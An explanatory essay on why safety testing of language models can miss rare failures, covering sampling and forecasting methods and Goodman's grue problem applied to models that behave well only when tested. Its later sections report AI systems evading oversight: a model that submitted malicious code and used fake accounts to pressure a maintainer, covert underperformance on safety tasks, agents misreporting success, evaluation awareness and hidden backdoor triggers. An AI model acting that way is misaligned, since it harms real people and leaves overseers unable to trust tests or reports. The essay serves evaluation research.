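Many safety tests send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this can miss. They gave 313 harmful queries from the public benchmark StrongREJECT to five models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. They added no jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a model's safety training. Each model gave one greedy answer per query and then 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. A language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

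| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is one query out of 313. A tester who saw only the greedy answers would have cleared the model on the other 312, including about 55 that later drew harmful answers. Sample size can also change how the models rank. Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but less safe with more than 1,000 answers per query.

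Severity explains the increase. If a model answers a certain query harmfully one time in 5,000, a single sampled answer has a 0.02% chance of exposing this, while 10,000 sampled answers have an 86% chance.

With so many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge could also have a large effect. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of queries with only harmless answers would have at least one marked harmful. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate on that model's answers was at most about one in 50,000, but the rate may have been higher for other models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. All five models are also small by current standards, so their percentages are a poor guide to the strongest systems. Still, the experiment shows that one refusal of a harmful query, even by a model with safety training, is weak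 evidence that the model always refuses that query.

### Importance sampling

Generating ten thousand answers to each query takes a lot of compute, but the sample is still too small to reveal a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sampled from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then corrected the estimate for the alteration.

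Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a certain query, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After drawing k answers from the altered model, the tester estimates the original model's probability of a harmful answer as

(1/k) × the sum, over the k answers, of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how much likelier it is from the original model than from the altered one. Imagine a query with only three possible answers:

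| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight p/q if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | Counts as 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |

The original model's true probability of harm is 0.001. Ten of its answers would include a harmful one only about 1% of the time, so the tester would almost always estimate the risk as zero. Ten answers from the altered model might be five refusals, three of A and two of B, which gives an estimate of (3 × 0.003 + 2 × 0.0005)/10 = 0.001, the true value. Five refusals, four of A and one of B would give 0.00125, which is still close.

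The method works well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If it never gave answer B, the tester would miss that part of the risk. If it gave B with a probability of 0.00001, B would have a weight of 10. The tester would almost never see B, but if it appeared once in ten answers, the estimate would be at least 100%. Estimates are correct on average, as Angell and colleagues note, but most can be too low when the altered model is badly chosen.

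In the experiments, importance sampling needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as ordinary sampling to get matching results. It could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas an ordinary sample of that size would contain no failures about 95% of the time. The method also worked for two less dramatic faults, telling users what they want to hear and inventing facts, and the reduction in answers needed was largest when these faults were rarest.

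Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any query for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no harmful one, so nothing confirms their smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one query to Phi-4. The method also requires knowing the probability of each answer under both models. Their way of altering a model requires access to its weights, the numbers set by training. Outside testers often lack this access.

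### The effect of rewording

Even a perfect estimate for one query applies only to that wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each query, without instructing it to defeat the safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four queries about biological threats, which left 309 queries. Paraphrasing often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

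One of the queries asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1.3 × 10^-7 for the original wording and 0.28 for the worst of the 25 paraphrases, about two million times as high. For Phi-4, it rose from about 9 × 10^-7 to 0.19. A tester who sampled 10,000 answers from Llama to the original wording would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful one, but would almost certainly see many if the same number of answers were split evenly across the 25 paraphrases.

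Repeating the tests in the original wording would therefore not have removed the blind spot. Testers who want to know whether a model ever helps with a certain request should try many wordings, then concentrate on the riskiest.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

No test set contains every wording that users will try, so the riskiest query may be one that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how risky that query will be. For each query in a test set, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that a model has refused every time may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so two models that refused every test query can have very different elicitation probabilities.

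They then extrapolate from the highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. This is roughly the probability to expect for the riskiest of n queries. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the quantity

−log(−log Q(n))

rises in a straight line with log n once n is large. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extend it to larger numbers.

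The line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the risk by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-8, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is 10^-4.5, or about one in 32,000. For the riskiest of a million, it is about one in 340.

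Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

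For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked whether each contained a keyword. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5.

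They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when a model answers up to 500,000 queries once each. This chance could be high even when no single query was very risky, because many small risks add up. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

The approach relies on ten queries, so an unusual test set can tilt the line. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, although attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in use would span six.

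A forecast can still give a developer good reason to doubt "not once" before anyone has seen a failure, but it can't support the claim that failures are impossible. If the fitted line rises at all, the forecast risk of the worst query approaches 100% as the number of queries grows without limit, so the method can at best indicate that the first failure will come only after many queries.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast for the paraphrased queries, using their own estimates. They put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and predicted the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups probably contained wordings of the same requests, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests.

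### Lower bounds that can refute "never"

Estimates and forecasts can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the probability of harm by searching the tree of possible answers to a fixed prompt. A model gives only one answer per draw, so they can add the probabilities of the harmful answers they find to get this bound.

Suppose a search finds two harmful answers, one with a probability of 0.0002 and the other with 0.00005. The model's probability of a harmful answer is then at least 0.00025, whatever the rest of the tree contains. This lower bound can only rise as the search continues. To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activity to judge which branches look promising. If this judgement is poor, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still correct.

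A lower bound above zero refutes "this model never gives a harmful answer to this prompt", even if nobody has ever sampled such an answer. It can also refute a claim that failures are rarer than some rate. The bound of 4 × 10^-7 for Llama 3.2 3B on the explosives prompt rules out a failure rate below one in ten million, but the rate could still be below one in a million.

A bound of zero, by contrast, doesn't support the claim that a model never gives harmful answers, because the search may have missed them. For example, when sampling from Phi-4 was limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step, the bound was zero at a temperature of 0.2 and about 4 × 10^-34 at 0.4. Temperature changes the probabilities of tokens but not their order, so both settings allow the same answers. Apart from computer rounding, the harmful answers found at 0.4 must also have been possible at 0.2, where the search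 didn't find them.

To support a claim that failures are rare, a developer needs an upper bound on their probability. With the same small budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling of Phi-4 at a temperature of 1 gave an upper bound of 0.26 at 95% confidence. The tree search gave a lower bound of 2 × 10^-14, so the two methods left a range of more than thirteen orders of magnitude. The tree search could in principle also give an upper bound that holds with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the complete answers it had found harmless. But those answers would need a total probability above 99.9999% to prove that the probability of harm is below one in a million.

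### Checking every possibility

A test that covers every case is certain to expose any failure that exists, so its severity is 100% and passing it proves the claim. Testers can run such a test when there are few enough cases to try them all. Suppose users can only choose from a menu of 1,000 fixed requests, and the model always picks the most likely next token. If the software and hardware also give the same answer whenever a request is repeated, 1,000 runs cover everything the system can do.

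A proof may also be possible when there are too many cases to run. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system satisfies a precise specification for every input in a stated set. For example, a unit in a neural network might receive two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and output 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. Since 2a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, the output is at most 2 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

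A verifier can calculate such ranges layer by layer through a network, but they may become too wide to be useful. Suppose two units always produce the same output and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. A verifier that tracks only each output's range, 0 to 2, will calculate that the difference lies between −2 and 2, so it can't prove that the difference stays below 1. A verifier's failure to prove a claim therefore doesn't show that the claim is false. More exact methods need more computation.

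In their 2026 review of related work, Nazeri and colleagues report significant progress for feedforward networks, which pass information through a fixed series of layers, and for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. For transformers, which underlie language models, they describe work on robustness, meaning guarantees that certain changes to an input won't change the result. For example, a verifier might try to prove that a monitor still flags a particular threat when any of its words are replaced with listed synonyms. If the threat has ten replaceable words with five options each, the proof covers about 9.8 million texts, far more than most test sets contain, but all of them are variants of one threat.

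The monitor claim covers every harmful output, and no one has a precise specification of harm. Nazeri and colleagues rely on what they call an oracle, which may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A proof that a model never produces anything the oracle rejects would be only as reliable as the oracle. They also consider existing verification techniques hard to apply to large language models, because the inputs and outputs are enormous, the models generate text randomly, one token at a time, and the probability of harm may be tiny.

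A language model has too many possible outputs for testers to solve this problem by checking every one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives the 10^640 possible sequences of 128 tokens mentioned earlier, and allowing only the ten most likely tokens at each step still leaves up to 10^128. A computer checking a billion billion answers every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10^35. Nazeri and colleagues define harm so that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever is added to it, which lets the search stop there and count every continuation as harmful. This saves little work in a proof of safety, because the search still has to follow every harmless beginning to its end in case it turns harmful.

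Greedy decoding leaves just one answer per prompt, but there are still too many prompts to check. If the system with the menu also let users type a ten-token request, there would be 10^50 possible requests.

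## Whether tested cases stand for untested ones

Developers can't test every possible request, so they have to infer how a model will behave on the untested ones. Limits on failure rates hold only if the tests are drawn at random from real use. Nelson Goodman found a more general problem, which is that any set of observed cases fits rival universal claims that imply different results for the next case.

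### Green and grue emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2036, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so each one is an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first claim implies that an emerald first examined in 2040 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

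Hempel's satisfaction criterion doesn't distinguish these claims. A report that emerald 1 is green and that someone examined it in 2026 entails that emerald 1 is grue. The report therefore entails both claims when they are restricted to the examined emeralds, so it confirms both. By the consequence condition, it also confirms both that emeralds first examined after 2036 are green and that they are blue. Likelihood ratios don't distinguish the claims either, because both make it certain that an emerald examined today is green.

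Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so we can't dismiss "grue" because its definition mentions one. "Bleen" means blue if examined before 2036 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2036 and bleen otherwise", and could object to "green" because its definition mentions a date.

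The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that, even after this swap, we can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell whether it is grue. When two such properties lead to conflicting predictions, he recommended projecting the one we can recognise without knowing the time or place.

### "Behaves well" and "behaves well when tested"

The emerald example carries over to AI models if uses of a model replace the emeralds and "part of a test" replaces "examined before 2036". Every passed test is an instance of both "the model behaves well" and "the model behaves well when tested". The second claim is weaker, because it follows from the first and makes no prediction about other uses. The exact counterpart of "all emeralds are grue" is a stronger claim, that the model behaves well when tested and badly otherwise. This report calls that the split claim.

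| Claim | Behaviour in tests | Behaviour in other uses |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well | Good | Good |
| The model behaves well when tested | Good | No prediction |
| The split claim | Good | Bad |

Suppose a tester gives "the model behaves well" a probability of 60%, the split claim 10%, and the remaining 30% to the claim that the model fails one use in ten, tested or not. After 100 passes, the tester can practically rule out the last claim. The probability that the model behaves well has risen to 86%, and that of the split claim to 14%. The passes confirmed both, but the odds between them are still 6 to 1, and a million more passes would not change that. The probability of "the model behaves well when tested" has risen from 70% to 99.999%, so the tests gave very strong support to a claim that matters little outside the laboratory.

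Examining an emerald doesn't affect its colour, but testing a model can affect its behaviour. The model may recognise the test. Even if it doesn't, test requests may be shorter or simpler than real ones. Developers may also have retrained the model until it passed, which selects for good behaviour on tests in particular. Unlike "grue", which a philosopher invented, "behaves well when tested" could therefore be true of a model for ordinary reasons.

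### Entrenchment, simplicity and mechanism

Goodman argued that we should project "green" because it is entrenched. People have successfully projected it from observed things to unobserved ones for a very long time, and nobody has done so with "grue". Quine reached the same conclusion about emeralds by appealing to natural kinds.

For a tester, entrenchment depends on how well predictions from earlier tests turned out, and that record is mixed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one safety test also tended to behave better in real use, which is some reason to keep using such tests to compare models. But after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Predictions based on "behaves well when watched" have also long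 succeeded, for example with drivers near speed cameras. And a record with earlier models may not carry over to newer ones. OpenAI warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial.

Another proposal is to give simpler claims a higher starting probability. A prior like Solomonoff's might halve a claim's probability for each extra binary digit needed to state it. If the exception for untested uses took ten more digits, the split claim would start with 1/1,024 of the plain claim's probability. This handles any single odd rival well, but there are up to 1,024 exceptions of that length, and together they could be as probable as the plain claim. Simplicity also depends on the language, as the swap with "bleen" showed. A model that already distinguishes tests from real use for other reasons may need very little added to it to behave differently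 in the two. Passes can't alter the odds between the claims, so a tester who prefers the plain claim for its simplicity is relying entirely on the prior.

Knowing the mechanism gives a tester a stronger reason to generalize from tested cases to untested ones. Emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and examining an emerald doesn't remove them. That is a much better reason to reject "grue" than the history of the word. Similarly, an engineer can read the code of a simple filter that deletes a listed string and see that no step depends on whether a test is under way.

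Nobody can yet read a large language model that way, but with fixed weights and settings, the probabilities of its outputs depend only on its input. The model therefore can't behave differently in a test unless something in the input differs. The split claim can be true only if the input contains a cue that distinguishes tests from other use, and testers can look for such cues.

### Arvan's argument that testing gives an illusion

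In the *Scientific American* opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that a language model can learn a practically infinite number of functions, while researchers can observe it in only a tiny part of the situations it might face. One such function is "tell humans the truth". Another is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Both fit all the data from before that date, so he concludes that no research could have shown which one a model had learned.

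No model gained power over humanity on that date, but the argument works equally well with a later date. Arvan extends it to research on models' internal workings, because this research also observes only a limited number of cases. He concludes that safety testing can at best create the illusion that the problem is solved. In his view, only the methods societies use on people, such as policing and deterrence, can produce adequate behaviour.

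One reply is that this argument would undermine all induction. All the evidence that copper conducts electricity also fits "copper conducts electricity until 2036", yet nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that copper will keep conducting. Arvan's own remedy has the same problem, since everything we know about deterrence also fits "deterrence works until 2036". The argument depends on the inference that if two hypotheses fit the data, we have no reason to prefer one. That inference is as invalid for language models as it is for copper. The existence of infinitely many rivals doesn't make each of them worth taking seriously, and Mayo's objection to "rigged" hypotheses applies to any hypothesis constructed merely to survive every test.

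Part of Arvan's argument still holds after this reply, because it doesn't rest on logic alone. Copper has no goals to advance by conducting well until 2036, but Arvan argues that a model with bad goals would have a reason to conceal them and would therefore pass tests. A tester who finds this plausible should give the split claim a much higher starting probability than the copper hypothesis, and the passes won't lower that probability. Arvan is also right that some conditions are missing from every test. No model has controlled a country's critical infrastructure, so testers can only simulate that.

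This supports a narrower conclusion than his. Good behaviour in recognisable tests is weak evidence about a model that might be concealing something, so other kinds of evidence are needed too. It doesn't show that such evidence could never be enough. Tests have also exposed a good deal of serious misbehaviour, so models don't always conceal their faults until it is too late.

### Whether anyone can calculate the mistakes in advance

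If tests are an uncertain guide, it would help to calculate how often a model will go wrong. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that this calculation can be infeasible even for a model that has learned to respond safely.

They treat writing a response as a guessing game in which the model predicts, at each step, whether a token belongs to the safest response. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest number of mistakes that the best player can guarantee not to exceed. For example, suppose each of two words may or may not belong in the safe response, and all four combinations are possible. An opponent who reveals each answer only after the guess can force two mistakes but not a third, so the dimension is 2.

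For large sets of possible responses, this number is extremely hard to find. Spelda and Stritecky rely on a result by Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein, who showed that, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, no fast algorithm can even approximate it to within a constant factor. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that we can't tell whether a response will be safe until the model has written it and someone has inspected it.

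They see an advantage in this, which they call safety symmetry. An attacker without access to the safe responses faces the same obstacle, so the attacker can't predictably steer the model into a particular unsafe response. Responsible users benefit from any testing and repair the developer does.

The result rules out one way of using knowledge of the mechanism but has little bearing on testing. A tester who samples 10,000 responses can estimate the failure rate without calculating Littlestone's dimension, just as a casino can measure a die's bias without working out its physics. For the same reason, the result seems to offer only limited reassurance about attackers. They don't need to predict which attack will work if they can try thousands, and Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite automated methods for finding prompts that break several models at once.

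### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

Researchers now measure whether models recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure measures suspicion, and a model can suspect a test without behaving any differently. But it still limits what passed tests can show about untested cases. Suppose a model with this rate of suspicion passes 10,000 random tests. It would have stated no suspicion in only about 400 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behavior, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If it might, the bound for uses where the model suspects nothing comes from those 400 tests alone, and is 0.75%.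 The second bound also assumes that the model stated every suspicion it had.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates the two matters by name. Evaluation awareness is recognising a test, and evaluation invariance is behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is in one. Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score that high means that readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to an actual choice. This is more than suspicion, but cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

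Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable real situations. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models stated that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

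Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and a false description moved performance in the opposite direction from a true one. The models' own guesses fit this pattern. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Presumably a model that expects planted instructions may mistake a real warning for one. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the experiment with descriptions doesn't depend on that matching.

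Earlier experiments suggested the opposite of Hsu and Arnesen's results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. The two sets of results concern different models and faults, so they don't necessarily conflict. Together, they make it unsafe to assume that test scores always make a model's behaviour look better than it is, or always worse.

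Failed tests therefore have to be projected to untested cases too. A failure refutes "the model never does this", but it may not show how the model behaves in use. In an extreme case, a lookup table containing only harmful answers to the test prompts would fail every test without ever harming a user.

A developer who explains away a failure by saying that the model knew it was in a simulation takes a risk, as the attack on a software project in July 2026 shows. UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious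 code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

The institute replayed the scenario in simulation, giving the model a summary of its actions so far. In some replays, the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this edit did not lower the attack rate. The model often reasoned that the target was simulated anyway, so the edit may not have changed its belief. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, which makes a belief that this was only a test a poor explanation for the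 attacks. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less in these replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. This is an example of Goodman's problem, because the same passed tests fit both explanations.

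### When limited capabilities carry the conclusion

Developers sometimes don't need to choose between the rival claims. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that conclusion in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

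The conclusion that the risk is low depends mostly on background knowledge about the limits on the model's capability. For the tester who was left with a 14% probability for the split claim, the overall risk from this source is 0.014% if a model that fits the claim would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a more capable model had the same test results but a 20% chance, the risk would be 2.8%. The alignment tests would be as good as before, but they would no longer support the conclusion that the risk is low.

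A model's behavior in capability tests can also differ from its behavior elsewhere. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report says that a model might deliberately underperform in an assessment, which researchers call sandbagging, to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A low score could therefore mean either that the model can't do the task or that it doesn't do it when tested. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. Based on examples withheld from the public, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

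### Tests that would separate the claims

A useful test has to be one for which "behaves well" and the split claim predict different results.

One approach is to keep the task the same and change only the cue. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. The model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. In most of the sessions that had first aroused suspicion, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors flagged nothing as misalignment. The comparison revealed a difference that reading the reasoning might have missed. It didn't reveal a motive, and one OpenAI researcher thought the model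 might simply consider the tasks dubious.

Finding that a changed cue makes no difference supports "behaves well" only if the model took notice of the change. The edited summaries in the UK AISI replays show how this condition can fail. Researchers can instead alter the model's internal signs of awareness, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described. This method does not depend on the model believing what it reads, but researchers have to find the right signs.

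Testers can also try to remove the cues. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them, while another model imitates the responses of software tools. Errors in those imitations can still reveal that it is a test. Suppose the best possible detector, shown an equal mix of tests and real uses, could classify 52% of them correctly, against 50% for guessing. Because the model's behaviour depends only on its input, its failure rates in tests and in use could then differ by at most 4 percentage points. That limit would be reassuring for a common fault but almost useless for a claim that failures are rarer than one in a million. To limit the difference to one in a million, even the best possible detector would have to classify no more than 50.00005% correctly. The detectors testers actually have may also be worse than the best possible one.

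Records of real use remove the need to disguise a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Such cases refute the claim that the model behaves well, but not the claim that it behaves well when tested. However, samples of real use miss rare failures, and some failures are too dangerous to wait for them to occur.

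Real use and tests can overlap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when Claude models broke into real computer systems, they had been told that they were in a simulation. The split claim therefore depends on whether a situation looks like a test to the model. If the model behaves worse when it believes it is in a simulation, perhaps because it thinks nobody can be hurt, then a real situation with the same cues is dangerous.

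Some of Arvan's rival hypotheses are easier to test than Goodman's. Nobody can check now what colour emeralds will be in 2040, but an ordinary language model learns the date from its input, so testers can tell it that the year is 2040. They can also tell it that it controls a power grid, though a capable model may detect that this is false. The hardest cues to test are those that testers can't reproduce, such as a secret password that someone planted during training. A model that misbehaved only on reading a random 20-character password would pass every test unless someone guessed the password. Testers would have to look for it in the training data or for its effects inside the model.
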